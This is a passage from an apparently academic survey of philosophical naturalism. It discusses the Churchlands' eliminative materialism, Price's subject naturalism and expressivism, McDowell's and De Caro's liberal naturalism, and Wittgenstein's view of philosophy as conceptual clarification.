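Matteo Morganti and Tuomas Tahko defend a moderate naturalism in which metaphysicians explore, largely a priori, what the world could be like, and scientific results help them decide which possibility is actual. Hawley similarly argues that even metaphysicians who know little science supply distinctions that others need. Ladyman and Ross reply that scientific findings almost never fit the categories that metaphysicians prepare for them. Yet their own argument about electrons relies on Leibniz's principle and on the idea of a basic identity, which philosophers developed long before quantum mechanics. This is good evidence that armchair work can be useful to naturalists, although they could not have learned how electrons behave from the armchair alone.

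Amanda Bryant is closer to Ladyman and Ross. She criticizes "free range" metaphysics, her term for theories that only have to meet conditions such as consistency, simplicity and intuitiveness. Too many incompatible theories can meet these conditions, so meeting them gives us little reason to believe any one of them. Her argument supports the demand for scientific constraints without requiring every metaphysical claim to unify two sciences. John Norton bases his case in *Against Metaphysics* (2026) on the older empiricist principle that we can learn contingent truths, those that could have been otherwise, only through experience. These arguments are more persuasive than the principle of naturalistic closure because they explain what is wrong with a theory that has no empirical support.

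The two sides also judge success differently. For Ladyman and Ross, metaphysics makes progress when a proposal unifies more of current science, and in a more enlightening way, than its rivals. For Morganti and Tahko, it would also make progress when scientific results ruled out some of the possibilities metaphysicians had described. Paul thinks metaphysicians can succeed by developing a range of theories, even if they never agree on one, and Dorr sees progress in how much more clearly they now state their claims. Hawley gives the example of Peter van Inwagen, who argued that the only composite objects are living things. He convinced few people but showed that the question of when objects compose something differs from the question of how a whole relates to its parts. Ladyman and Ross could accept this as a useful clarification, but they would not count it as a discovery about the world until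 it helped connect the sciences.

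## The Churchlands: replacing the everyday picture of the mind

Ladyman and Ross think that physicists have discredited our everyday picture of matter. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland think that neuroscientists may do the same to our everyday picture of the mind. In that picture, people act on their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to some proposition, as when someone believes *that it will rain*. Eliminative materialism is the claim that such states belong to a false theory, which neuroscience will replace.

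The Churchlands owe a good deal to Quine. In *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy* (2015), an interview with Bruno Mölder, Patricia Churchland said *Word and Object* convinced her that no analytic truths are worth caring about. She recalled that she and Paul argued about it for weeks before he agreed. Their view of the mind depends on this claim, because if "people act on their beliefs and desires" were true by meaning alone, no discovery about the brain could count against it.

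### Belief and desire as parts of a theory

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, first argues that our everyday understanding of one another is an empirical theory, which he calls "folk psychology". We explain and predict what people do by mentioning their beliefs and desires, and he thinks we could not do this without some rough laws. He points out that these laws have the same form as laws of physics:

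- If a body has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- If a person believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that *q*.

The first law holds for any numbers and relies on arithmetic. The second holds for any propositions and relies on logic.

Treating folk psychology as a theory helps with the problem of how we know that other people have minds. We accept that they do because this explains their behaviour better than any rival hypothesis. But a theory can turn out to be false, and Churchland denies that we can defend this one by looking inward, since we describe what we find there in the theory's own terms. People once made a similar mistake when they looked up and thought they saw a sphere of stars turning above them.

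He then judges folk psychology as scientists would judge any theory. It explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness, or how we catch a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it describes as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes. But babies and animals learn without language, and a child must first learn how to form and store such attitudes.

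The theory has also barely changed in more than two thousand years. Churchland thinks we are hardly better at explaining people's behaviour with it than Sophocles was. The main change is that people apply it to fewer things, since they no longer attribute anger to the wind or jealousy to the moon.

Churchland's last complaint is that beliefs and desires have no visible place in the account of human beings that runs from particle physics through biology to neuroscience. He compares them to the spirits by which alchemists explained why metals shine and melt. Chemists dropped those spirits instead of discovering what they really were. He considers folk psychology "quite probably" false, but in 1981 he claims only that we should take its elimination seriously.

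The lack of fit with neuroscience is the most serious of these complaints. On the others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the defenders' reply that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false, and that folk psychology has inspired fruitful research in scientific psychology. It is also doubtful that anyone ever used talk of beliefs to explain how we catch a ball.

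Functionalists reply that a belief is defined by what causes it and what it causes, so a human and an android could share one. On this view, we shouldn't expect to find beliefs by examining neurons, just as we wouldn't expect to find a program's symbols by examining a computer's wiring. Churchland objects that this defence would protect any theory, however bad. In Churchland's parody, an alchemist under pressure from chemists could say that being "ensouled by mercury" is just the functional state of being shiny and melting when heated, and that many materials can be in that state.

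The parody shows that redescribing a theory in functional terms does not make it a good one. But some functional categories are legitimate. Money can be metal, paper or electronic records, and economists study it as a single category because this helps them explain what people do. Whether belief is more like money or the alchemist's mercury depends on how much the category of belief explains.

### Neurophilosophy and the co-evolution of theories

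Patricia Churchland came to neuroscience in the 1970s, after failing to learn the anatomy of the thalamus from a textbook. Churchland (2024), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls that the head of neuroanatomy at Manitoba's medical school let her attend lectures and gave her a human brain to dissect. She also joined the neurologists on their weekly rounds. One patient was a dairy farmer who, after a stroke, could no longer recognise his wife's face, his own face in a mirror, or the faces of his cows. He had no other symptoms, and it would be hard to work out by reflection alone that a person could lose only this ability.

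In 1986 Patricia Churchland published *Neurophilosophy*, which combined a five-chapter introduction to neuroscience with philosophy of science and a long chapter on current theories of brain function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* calls it a major turning point in philosophers' interest in neuroscience. Most of them had been functionalists who thought the details of the brain did not matter to a theory of the mind. She remembers Daniel Dennett and others comparing her work to studying a program by looking at the motherboard. She answered that the brain has no separate software, partly because it changes physically as it learns.

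The book's main proposal is that theories of the mind and theories of the brain should "co-evolve". Psychologists describe the abilities that neuroscientists need to explain. Neuroscientists' findings may then lead psychologists to revise their categories, which in turn guide further work on the brain. Churchland (1982) had already argued in *Mind-Brain Reduction* that reduction is primarily a transition between theories and only secondarily a relation between phenomena. On this view, we cannot tell whether mental states are brain states just by comparing today's concept of belief with today's neuroscience, because both may change.

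Self-control is one of her examples. We usually speak of it as a single trait, but putting off a reward and cancelling an action already under way involve somewhat different circuits in the brain. They also come apart in behaviour, since some rats are good at the first and bad at the second. (Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object to much neuroscientific language on the ground that only whole people or animals, and not their brains, can know or decide things.)

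### The success of everyday predictions

If a friend in another city agrees to meet you under the station clock at noon next Friday, you can predict where she will be to within a few metres. No neuroscientist could do the same from a scan of her brain. Jerry Fodor and others argue that the best explanation of such successes is that folk psychology is roughly true.

The Churchlands reply that false theories can seem successful too. People who believed in phlogiston or a vital force counted the successes and discounted the failures until they had a better theory. This is a fair warning, but the alchemists are a poor parallel, because Churchland himself says they owed their results more to practical skills learned from a master than to their theory. Your prediction about your friend, by contrast, depends on exactly what you think she believes. If she thinks you said one o'clock, you should expect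 her an hour later. Something in her must therefore carry the information about the time and place.

This information need not take the form of a sentence, and Patricia Churchland says the Churchlands' main target was the assumption that it does. She cites "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is at a particular spot and again when it rests and rehearses the route. She concludes that the rat's knowledge of the way home is more like a map than a sentence. But the rat still represents where home is, and one could reasonably call this a belief in a different format.

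Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's *In Defence of Folk Psychology* defends beliefs and desires against the Churchlands. Jackson and Pettit are among the philosophers who think that folk psychology makes few claims about our inner workings. If they are right, folk psychology is compatible with many possible discoveries about the brain.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a more specific challenge to the everyday picture. It drew on connectionist networks, computer models made of many simple connected units. Some of these networks store every item of information across the same connections. We ordinarily assume that one belief can move a person to act while another plays no part. Someone who believes that there is beer in the kitchen and that the floor there needs sweeping may go only because of the first belief. If human memory worked like these networks, they argued,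 no separate states would correspond to the two beliefs. Critics replied that better analysis can pick out which stored information made the difference. The argument also depends on such models being right about human memory.

### Is folk psychology a theory at all?

Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle deny that we talk about beliefs in order to describe the inner causes of behaviour. Simulation theorists, such as Robert Gordon, object instead that we predict what other people will do by imagining their situation and letting our own decision-making run on pretend beliefs and desires. We would then need no theory of how minds work.

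Studies of children have not settled the matter. Three-year-olds have trouble understanding that someone else may have a false belief. Simulation theorists take this as a sign that the children attribute their own knowledge to other people. Their opponents reply that children attribute beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others, and seem to go through stages like those of someone acquiring a theory.

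To avoid the dispute over whether folk psychology is a theory, eliminativists need only say that our concept of belief sets requirements that nothing meets. Cherubs are not part of any scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist. Patricia Churchland accordingly calls folk psychology a theory only in a very weak sense, and is happy to call it an "explanatory framework" instead.

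This reply keeps elimination possible but weakens the case for it. Lack of progress counts against a theory that people use to explain things, but much less against a practice with other purposes, such as making promises or giving advice.

### Believing that there are no beliefs

Many critics think eliminative materialism refutes itself. Their argument runs:

1. To assert something, a person must believe it.
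2. The eliminativist asserts that there are no beliefs.
3. Therefore, the eliminativist has at least one belief, and what she asserts is false.

Paul Churchland answers with an analogy he credits to Patricia. In it, a seventeenth-century vitalist thinks living things differ from dead ones because they contain a vital spirit. He tells a critic that it is absurd for her to deny this, because if she had no vital spirit she would be dead, and her words would be meaningless noise. The vitalist has assumed the theory in dispute. In the same way, the first premise above is part of folk psychology, so an eliminativist can reject it.

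Churchland added a reply in 1998, which is quoted in Tümkaya's *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (2022). He conceded that an eliminativist who uses today's vocabulary runs into conflicts of this kind, but took them as a sign of how deep the proposed change is. People with a new psychological framework could use it to deny the old one without contradiction.

These replies show that the thesis is not a contradiction, since "There are no beliefs" could be true even if nobody could sincerely assert it. But the analogy with vitalism is imperfect. Biologists can now explain in detail what makes an organism alive without mentioning a vital spirit, while eliminativists have no comparable account of what makes an assertion different from noise. Paul Boghossian argues that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences, in which case the eliminativist's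 own claims could not be true or false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey, who defend eliminativism against this charge, admit that eliminativists would need a theory of language that does without truth conditions. They think this makes the view implausible but not incoherent, which seems about right.

### Memory, demons and light

When scientists replace a theory, they sometimes conclude that the things it described never existed, as with the demons that people once blamed for strange behaviour. In other cases, they conclude that the things exist but were misunderstood. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected what people had thought about light but did not deny that it existed.

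Researchers divided the familiar category of memory. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could not remember new events for more than a short time. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became much better at it, although he did not remember having done it before.

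In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. These patients failed to learn the habit of predicting the weather from sets of cards, but they remembered the training session. People with amnesia learned the habit but remembered the session poorly. Psychologists therefore distinguish *declarative memory*, for facts and events, from memory for skills and habits, and divide both further. According to Patricia Churchland, ordinary people have begun to adopt the distinction, and may say that their declarative memory is bad but their skill memory is still good.

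Philosophers had made a similar distinction without experiments. Henri Bergson separated habit from recollection in 1896, and Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in the 1940s. But they could not have discovered by reflection that the two depend on different parts of the brain, or that an injury could destroy one and spare the other.

No one concluded from this work that there are no memories, so memory is a good example of co-evolution but a poor one of elimination. William Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, uses the term "category dissolution" for proposals to drop a category whose members are real. Edouard Machery, for example, wants psychologists to stop using the category "concept" because it covers several quite different kinds of stored information. Similarly, botanists have no use for the category "weed", but there are certainly weeds. Even dissolution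 would go too far for memory, since psychologists still find the general category useful.

Belief could follow the same course, with separate accounts of what a person can put into words and what a rat knows about its surroundings. There may then be no clear answer to whether we should say that beliefs do not exist or that they are not what we thought. Stich, once a leading eliminativist, came to doubt the view because he found no principled way to say how wrong a theory must be before we conclude that the things it describes do not exist. In 1960, Quine had similarly suggested that there is no real difference between eliminating mental states and explaining them as bodily ones.

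### From elimination to revision

Patricia Churchland told Mölder in 2015 that she no longer uses the label "eliminative materialist" and wishes she and Paul had never used the word "eliminate". She said the idea was a prediction that some everyday concepts might change as people learn more about the brain. She expects others, such as the concept of a goal, to survive largely intact. Her 2024 autobiography similarly says Paul's early suggestion was that everyday concepts might be revised, "perhaps quite radically". According to Tümkaya, the Churchlands had accepted by 1988 that "revisionary materialism" would have been a more accurate name.

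She attributes the stronger reading mostly to critics who misread them. This is fair on consciousness, since the 1981 article is about propositional attitudes. But the critics had good grounds on belief. The later statements are a retreat from Paul Churchland's claim in that article that the correct account of cognition would resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

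Philosophers still disagree about what eliminativism was. Ramsey treats it as a claim about which mental states do not exist. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, replies that its founders, among them Quine, Richard Rorty and Stich, were mainly proposing a method for revising, replacing or dropping psychological concepts in response to science. On this reading, elimination is only one possible result. Tümkaya also points out that few philosophers clearly count as eliminativists under Ramsey's definition. Tümkaya's reading makes the position easier to defend but much less distinctive, because anyone who thinks philosophy is continuous with science should already be willing to revise psychological concepts in this way.

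Some philosophers still deny that a familiar part of the mind exists, but their target is usually consciousness. Keith Frankish defends *illusionism*, the view that introspection misrepresents our experiences as having special felt qualities. He is motivated partly by the difficulty of fitting such qualities into a physical world, and Churchland made much the same complaint about beliefs.

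## Naturalism without reduction to science: Price, McDowell, De Caro and Macarthur

Other things besides beliefs are hard to find in a scientific description of the world. A physicist could record the position of every particle in a courtroom without mentioning that the verdict was unjust, what the word "guilty" means, or whether the judge had a good reason to adjourn. She would use numbers, but she couldn't say where they are. Huw Price, in *Naturalism and the fate of the M-worlds*, lists morality, modality (what is possible or necessary), meaning and the mental among the topics that modern science seems to threaten. The *placement problem* is the task of finding room for such things in the world that science describes.

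In *Between the Placement Problem and the Reconciliation Problem*, De Caro (2023) sorts the usual responses into three kinds. Reductionists identify the troublesome thing with something scientists can study. Richard Boyd, for example, takes goodness to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs. Eliminativists deny that the thing exists, as Paul Churchland once did with beliefs. "Mysterians" such as Colin McGinn think there is a solution but that human minds cannot grasp it. De Caro is dissatisfied with all three, and observes that no particular reduction has won much support.

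Price and a group of philosophers who call themselves liberal naturalists think the problem rests on a mistake. Price locates the mistake in an assumption about language, while liberal naturalists locate it in the assumption that only scientists can tell us what exists. (Both owe a good deal to Wittgenstein.)

### What does "good" stand for?

In *Naturalism without Representationalism* (2004), Price distinguishes two kinds of naturalist. An object naturalist holds that the world contains only what scientists study, and asks where things like goodness fit into it. A subject naturalist starts from what scientists tell us about ourselves, and asks why natural creatures like us talk about goodness at all. We can set out the object naturalist's reasoning like this:

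1. People call some things "good".
2. The word "good" stands for a property.
3. The only real properties are those that scientists can describe.
4. Therefore, either goodness is a property that scientists can describe, or nothing is good.

Price questions the second premise. He calls the general assumption behind it *representationalism*, the view that the job of statements is to represent how things are. Grammar alone doesn't establish that statements have this job. As Quine pointed out, "sake" is a noun, but we don't take it to name an object when we talk of doing something for a friend's sake. Whether "good" stands for anything is a question about how humans use a word, so we should answer it by studying humans. Price concludes that subject naturalism comes first, because an object naturalist needs its support before she has a placement problem to solve.

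He also doubts that she will get this support. One reason is that many philosophers hold a *deflationary* view of truth and reference, on which calling "snow is white" true is just another way of saying that snow is white. Similarly, saying that "good" stands for goodness is trivial, since the same holds for any meaningful word of this type. It doesn't imply a relation between the word and some part of the world that we could follow to find out what goodness is.

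Another reason is that meaning is itself one of the things to be placed. In *Representationalism Revisited* (2014), Price defends his claim that the object naturalist's usual method cannot work for semantic words such as "refers". To place reference, she has to ask what "refers" refers to, so she already relies on the relation she is looking for. Suppose that on one theory a word refers to whatever usually causes people to use it, and on another it refers to whatever best fits their beliefs. Each theory could give its own answer to what "refers" refers to, and each answer might support the theory that produced it.

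Price explains how we use "good" and "refers" without mentioning reference. He doesn't conclude that these words fail to refer. To claim that, he would need a theory of what reference is, and he would face the difficulty that Boghossian raised for eliminativists.

Price argues persuasively that the object naturalist relies on an assumption about language. A naturalist like Kornblith might object that we can start with samples instead of words, as chemists did with gold. Boyd could likewise study friendship, health and other things we call good. But people who disagree about what is good often disagree about the samples too, and it is the way we talk that makes us think the samples have something in common. Whether the assumption about language is false in a particular case is, by Price's own standards, an empirical question, and Boyd's theory could still turn out to be right about "good".

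### Why we say that things are probable

Price needs to show that we can explain such talk without first finding something for it to represent. His earliest example was probability. In his 1981 doctoral thesis, he argued that "it is probable that" changes the force of a claim but not its sense. Someone who says "it will probably rain" makes the same claim as someone who says "it will rain", but commits herself to it less firmly. At the time he denied that such remarks are strictly true or false, and he compares this with Carnap's view that value judgments are disguised commands.

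It is easy to see why people would need to talk this way. Suppose a farmer can cut her hay today. She will gain £100 if the weather stays dry and lose £50 if it rains. If she is 80 per cent confident that it will rain, she should expect cutting to cost her £20 on average:

0.2 × £100 − 0.8 × £50 = −£20.

At 50 per cent, she should expect to gain £25. She has to decide before she knows the weather, so it matters how confident she is, and it helps if her neighbours can tell her how confident they are and why. This explains why people argue about probabilities and ask for evidence. So far the explanation involves only uncertain people with decisions to make, so we don't have to suppose that tomorrow's rain has a further property of being probable.

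An account of "good" could follow the same pattern. People who live together need to influence one another's choices, so it is useful for them to express approval in a form that others can question.

Claims about force have trouble with longer sentences, however. Consider this argument:

- If it will probably rain, the match is off.
- It will probably rain.
- Therefore, the match is off.

Someone who accepts the first line needn't be confident that it will rain, so "probably" cannot express her confidence there. But if the word does something different in the second line, it is unclear why the argument is valid. Peter Geach made this objection to similar accounts of moral language in the 1960s. It is less damaging to Price's later view, because he now accepts that "it will probably rain" can be true in the deflationary sense, and so can appear in arguments like any other statement. He still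 has to explain how a phrase whose purpose is to express confidence came to work this way.

Probability also appears in physics. An atom of radium-226 has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. Like the farmer, physicists need to know how confident to be, but 50 per cent confidence serves them well here because of something about radium. Explaining their success therefore means mentioning the atoms as well as the physicists. This doesn't refute Price's account of what the word "probability" is for, but it makes it harder to separate talk of probability from talk that describes the world.

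### Does scientific talk represent the world?

Philosophers who explain moral talk as Price does are called expressivists, and most apply the idea only to certain topics. They think "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude but "water contains hydrogen" represents a fact. Price, a *global* expressivist, extends the approach to all language, including science. In *Should expressivists go global?*, Simpson (2023) identifies two main arguments for this step and rejects both.

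There are two arguments for extending expressivism to scientific claims. The first is that deflationary views of truth and reference leave no substantial notion of representation for scientific claims to satisfy. The second appeals to the success of expressivism about particular topics. If expressivists can explain why moral claims behave like statements of fact without saying that those claims represent moral facts, the same explanation should work for claims about hydrogen.

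The second argument does not account for a difference between the two cases. We have to mention hydrogen to explain why chemists say that water contains it, since they collected and weighed it. But we can explain why people condemn cruelty by mentioning pain, sympathy and the need to cooperate, without adding that cruelty is wrong. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist about morality, used a similar contrast to argue against extending expressivism to all language.

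In *Pluralism, 'world' and the primacy of science*, Price (2013) distinguishes two notions of representation that philosophers have tended to combine. The first, *e-representation*, depends on the external environment, as when the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the amount of petrol in the tank. A statement has the second, *i-representation*, if it has a role in reasoning, so that it follows from some statements and supports others. "Cruelty is wrong" and "water contains hydrogen" both have such a role, but the claim about water may also track something, much as the gauge does.

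This distinction seems right, but it makes Price's global expressivism less radical than its name suggests. He can call the view global because i-representation covers all statements, while allowing that scientific talk is especially good at tracking the environment. A more cautious expressivist could agree with nearly all of this. Whether expressivism is global also matters little for the placement problem. To avoid having to find goodness among the objects of physics, we need only show that "good" has a function other than tracking the environment, whatever we conclude about "hydrogen".

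### McDowell's second nature

John McDowell distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Suppose a friend asks why you are carrying an umbrella, and you say that the forecast was bad. Your answer shows that it makes sense to carry one. A physiologist could explain how your fingers closed around the handle, but her explanation would not show whether you were being sensible. McDowell borrows a phrase from Wilfrid Sellars and says that your answer places your action in the *space of reasons*, where one thing can justify another or fail to. In *Mind and World* (1994), he contrasts this with the "realm of law", in which we explain an event by showing that it follows a general pattern.

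The contrast is between two kinds of explanation, and McDowell leaves open whether reasons can also be causes. It would be hard for him to deny that they can, since a person can have two reasons to do something and act on only one of them.

McDowell thinks modern philosophers have made reasons look mysterious by identifying nature with the realm of law. They then have to explain reasons in terms of things that are not reasons, or else place them outside nature. (Jaegwon Kim makes a related complaint, that Quine left norms out of epistemology.) McDowell suggests instead that nature includes more than the realm of law. He takes from Aristotle the idea of a *second nature*, meaning the abilities and habits that people acquire through upbringing and that become natural to them. Children are not born knowing that another person's pain is a reason to help, but normal children can learn this as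 they learn to talk. Since ordinary animals with human brains can learn to recognize such reasons, the ability doesn't require anything supernatural.

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism", McDowell imagines a wolf that has acquired reason. Wolves need to hunt together, but this wolf can ask why he should join in when he could stay behind and still eat some of the prey. We can't answer him just by telling him what wolves normally do or need, because he is asking whether those facts give *him* a reason to hunt. McDowell uses the example against philosophers who hope to derive the demands of morality directly from facts about human nature.

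People can also learn to respond to things that are not reasons. In 413 BC the Athenian army delayed its retreat from Syracuse because of an eclipse of the Moon, and lost almost everything. The soldiers had learned to treat an eclipse as a reason to wait. McDowell answers that people can criticise what they have learned, though only by using other things they have learned. He applies Neurath's image of the ship to ethics, as Quine did to science. This reasonably describes how people correct one another. But upbringing explains only how we come to respond to reasons, and the Athenians came to fear eclipses in much the same way. It doesn't explain what makes something a good reason, and McDowell doesn't think this needs the kind of explanation that would satisfy a scientific naturalist.

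### What liberal naturalists add to nature

Mario De Caro and David Macarthur gave the name "liberal naturalism" to views of this kind in 2004. De Caro now defines it by three claims:

1. Some real things are irreducible to anything in a science-based account of what exists, although they are compatible with it.
2. Some legitimate ways of understanding, such as conceptual analysis and introspection, are likewise irreducible to science but compatible with it.
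3. On some questions, philosophy is not continuous with science in content, method or purpose, although it should not conflict with science.

Liberal naturalists have no placement problem because they don't think that reasons or persons must be part of the scientific account of the world to be real. De Caro acknowledges that they instead face a "reconciliation problem", which is to explain how different descriptions of the same thing are related, such as a judge's and a neuroscientist's descriptions of a defendant.

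Some liberal naturalists, including Macarthur, think the two descriptions are so different that they don't conflict. De Caro worries that this makes it hard to see how both can be about the same person. Others say that minds and values emerge from complex physical systems and that we cannot explain them by looking at the parts. De Caro objects that calling the relation emergence doesn't explain why it holds.

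De Caro prefers an answer based on *global supervenience*. On this view, two worlds exactly alike physically would also be alike in every other way, including what people think and which actions are wrong. We have to compare whole worlds because what a person thinks can depend on her surroundings. Two people with identical brains could be thinking about different women if one had met Anna and the other had met Anna's twin. Global supervenience doesn't give us a reduction, because indefinitely many physical arrangements could amount to the same belief.

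Supervenience rules out mental differences without physical differences, but many philosophers with very different views accept it. Functionalists do, and De Caro reports McDowell's observation that even G. E. Moore, who thought goodness was a non-natural property, could accept it for values. Supervenience therefore can't show that liberal naturalists have found a distinctive way to count values as natural.

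### Is liberal naturalism unstable?

Ram Neta argues that there is no room for a view between scientific naturalism and supernaturalism. His objection takes the form of a dilemma:

- If the reasons and values that liberal naturalists accept are reducible to what the natural sciences describe, then liberal naturalism is just scientific naturalism.
- If they are not reducible, then liberal naturalists believe in something beyond nature, which is supernaturalism.

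Liberal naturalists reject the second step. De Caro points out that many philosophers of chemistry doubt that chemistry reduces to physics, and nobody thinks this makes molecules supernatural. The example shows that something can be irreducible to physics without being supernatural. But chemistry is itself a natural science, so the example doesn't fully support liberal naturalists, who believe in things that no science describes.

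They therefore need another way to say what is wrong with ghosts and gods. De Caro proposes that we reject anything that contradicts our best theories, and anything we would add to an area that scientists already explain well. Intelligent design, the theory that a higher intelligence guided evolution, fails the second test even if it contradicts no law of nature, because natural selection and genetics explain the evolution of species without it.

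This is a better answer, and it suggests that the objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Norms pass the test fairly easily. A psychologist can explain why the Athenians believed that the eclipse was a warning, but her explanation doesn't compete with the claim that they had no good reason to believe it. Free will is more difficult. If a free choice is something irreducible that makes a person's arm move, it belongs to an area that physiologists already explain, if incompletely, and Papineau's causal argument applies to it. A liberal naturalist can avoid this by saying that the choice consists in what happens in the brain, but this brings her close to the physicalists she wanted to disagree with.

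The social sciences raise a problem for the other side of the dilemma. Historians and economists describe persons, promises and money. If history and economics count as sciences, much of what liberal naturalists want to protect already has a place in science, and a scientific naturalist with a broad view of science could accept it. Liberal naturalists would then have only the norms themselves left to protect, since a sociologist can report that people think a promise is binding without saying whether it is.

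Hutto reports that "relaxed naturalists", who also want an alternative to scientific naturalism, fear that liberal naturalism may be "too liberal". They think Macarthur's version in particular doesn't take a clear position on what exists or explain enough about how philosophers and scientists can work together.

De Caro also answers an argument from the success of science, similar to Kornblith's. According to this argument, scientists have explained so much since the seventeenth century that we might expect them to explain free will and consciousness too. De Caro replies that methods that worked in one domain need not work in another. This reply needs more support in the case of consciousness, because scientists have already extended their methods to living things and heredity, where people once thought those methods would fail. His reply is more convincing for norms, since explaining why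 people do something is different from deciding whether they should.

### How much continuity remains

Price keeps a large part of the continuity thesis. He thinks philosophers should defer to scientists where their concerns overlap, and his account of why people talk about probability is a hypothesis about humans that anthropologists or psychologists could find evidence against, for instance by studying how children learn the word "probably". In practice Price has mostly defended such hypotheses by argument, so he faces the same question as Quine about how scientific his own work is. His approach also leaves some questions unanswered. A subject naturalist may discover what people use "good" for, but would still need moral argument to decide whether eating meat is good.

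The liberal naturalists give up much more. De Caro (2013), in *Naturalismo scientifico e naturalismo liberalizzato*, says they differ most from scientific naturalists over the continuity thesis. They accept what we called constraint and are happy to use scientific results, but they think philosophy also has methods of its own. Liberal naturalism is therefore a form of exceptionalism about method.

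Some of its supporters want to protect philosophy from becoming a minor branch of science. Spiegel (2021), in *Naturalism, Quietism, and the Threat to Philosophy*, says scientific naturalists want philosophers to hand questions over to natural scientists where warranted and to imitate scientific methods on the rest. He argues that this could end philosophy as an independent discipline. This possibility gives philosophers a reason to care about the dispute, but it doesn't show that their methods are reliable.

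De Caro offers better evidence from the history of science, where he finds that philosophical ideas contributed to scientific discoveries. Galileo believed that the world is geometrically as simple as possible, which led him to accept Copernicus's system, in which the Earth goes round the Sun, but also to reject Kepler's correct claim that the planets move in ellipses. So scientists do rely on philosophical assumptions, and these can be fruitful. But it took astronomical observations to show that Galileo's assumption had led him to the right view of the Sun and the wrong view of the orbits. A defender of continuity would say that we should expect philosophical ideas to be tested this way.

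## The Wittgensteinian view that philosophy clarifies concepts

Observations can count for or against philosophers' claims about the world, such as Galileo's assumption that it is geometrically simple. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) thought that philosophers should not make such claims. In his view, a philosophical problem shows that we have become confused about our own concepts, and philosophers should try to remove the confusion. This view challenges the continuity thesis more radically than liberal naturalism does, because it implies that philosophers and scientists do not even have the same aim.

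### Clarification without theories

Wittgenstein's first book, *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), identifies natural science with the totality of true propositions, which leaves no truths about the world for philosophers to discover. He therefore places philosophy above or below the natural sciences but not beside them (remark 4.111), and calls it an activity, not a doctrine (4.112). A successful philosopher makes other propositions clear and has no "philosophical propositions" to report. Wittgenstein adds that Darwin's theory has no more to do with philosophy than any other scientific hypothesis.

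At that time Wittgenstein also believed that every proposition has one complete analysis, which would reveal a hidden logical order. He later admitted that he had required language to have this order rather than discovered it there. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953; revised 4th ed. 2009), he instead directs philosophers to how people actually use words. In section 109 he rules out theories, hypotheses and explanations, and allows only description.

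Wittgenstein thinks philosophical problems do not come from a lack of information. If we don't know the specific gravity of hydrogen, we have to measure it. But Saint Augustine wrote that he knew what time is as long as nobody asked him, but not when he tried to explain it. Augustine could already tell the time and talk about yesterday. Wittgenstein thinks someone in his position needs to be reminded of what he knows, in an order that lets him see how the uses of a word are connected.

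Wittgenstein blames metaphysics on the imitation of science in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s (available online from the Wittgenstein Project). Scientists try to explain many phenomena by a few laws. Philosophers who admire this look for the one thing all cases of knowledge have in common, and ignore the particular cases that could have helped them.

### How can anyone measure time?

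Augustine's puzzle is a good test of the method. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. We cannot measure the past, because it is gone.
2. We cannot measure the future, because it has not yet come.
3. We cannot measure the present, because it has no length.
4. Therefore, we cannot measure time.

Since people do measure time, Augustine looked for something else they might be measuring, and concluded that it is in the mind. A note is over by the time we know how long it lasted, but it has left an impression in memory that we can still measure.

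In the Blue Book, Wittgenstein suggests that Augustine was thinking of time as a kind of length. If a band moves past a narrow window, two marks on it may be so far apart that one has gone by the time the other arrives. We could not then hold a ruler against both. If measuring time were like this, it would seem impossible.

But we measure time by taking readings at different moments and comparing them. If a clock shows 7:00 when a concert begins and 8:30 when it ends, we subtract the first reading from the second. We take each reading at the time it occurs, so the beginning of the concert doesn't have to be present together with the end. The first premise seemed to follow from "it is gone" only because Augustine assumed that we can measure a thing only when all of it is present, which is true of measuring a table with a ruler but not of measuring time.

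Dissolving the puzzle removes the reason for asking how it is possible to measure time, without defining time or teaching us anything new about it. Wittgenstein thinks the question "What is time?" misleads us into supposing that we are puzzled because we lack a definition, though we can't define "chair" very well either and that doesn't trouble us. We try "the motion of the heavenly bodies", see that it is wrong, and look for the right definition.

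This is a convincing solution, and we no longer need Augustine's theory about memory. It also resembles the method Papineau recommends, since he solves the puzzle about mirrors by exposing a hidden assumption. Papineau would call the assumption a false belief about the world, while Wittgenstein would say that Augustine had mixed up two uses of the word "measure". But the solution doesn't address other questions about time, such as whether only the present exists. Comparing clocks with rulers doesn't show that this question also rests on a confusion, so a Wittgensteinian would have to show that separately.

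### Hacker's objections to Quine

Peter Hacker, an Oxford philosopher who helped to translate the 2009 edition of the *Investigations*, is the best-known defender of this approach against naturalism. In *Passing by the Naturalistic Turn* (2006), he argues that Quine's attack on analyticity would not make philosophy continuous with science even if it succeeded. Continuity would follow only if philosophy consisted of statements that nothing but analyticity could distinguish from scientific ones. Hacker denies that philosophers who clarify concepts end up with a set of analytic truths.

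He also separates the analytic/synthetic distinction from the a priori/empirical one. Kant thought that arithmetic is synthetic but a priori, so giving up the first distinction need not mean giving up the second. When astronomers confirmed Newton's mechanics, they did not add support to the theorems of the calculus. This is a good objection to what Quine wrote in 1951, though Quine later conceded much of the point about mathematics.

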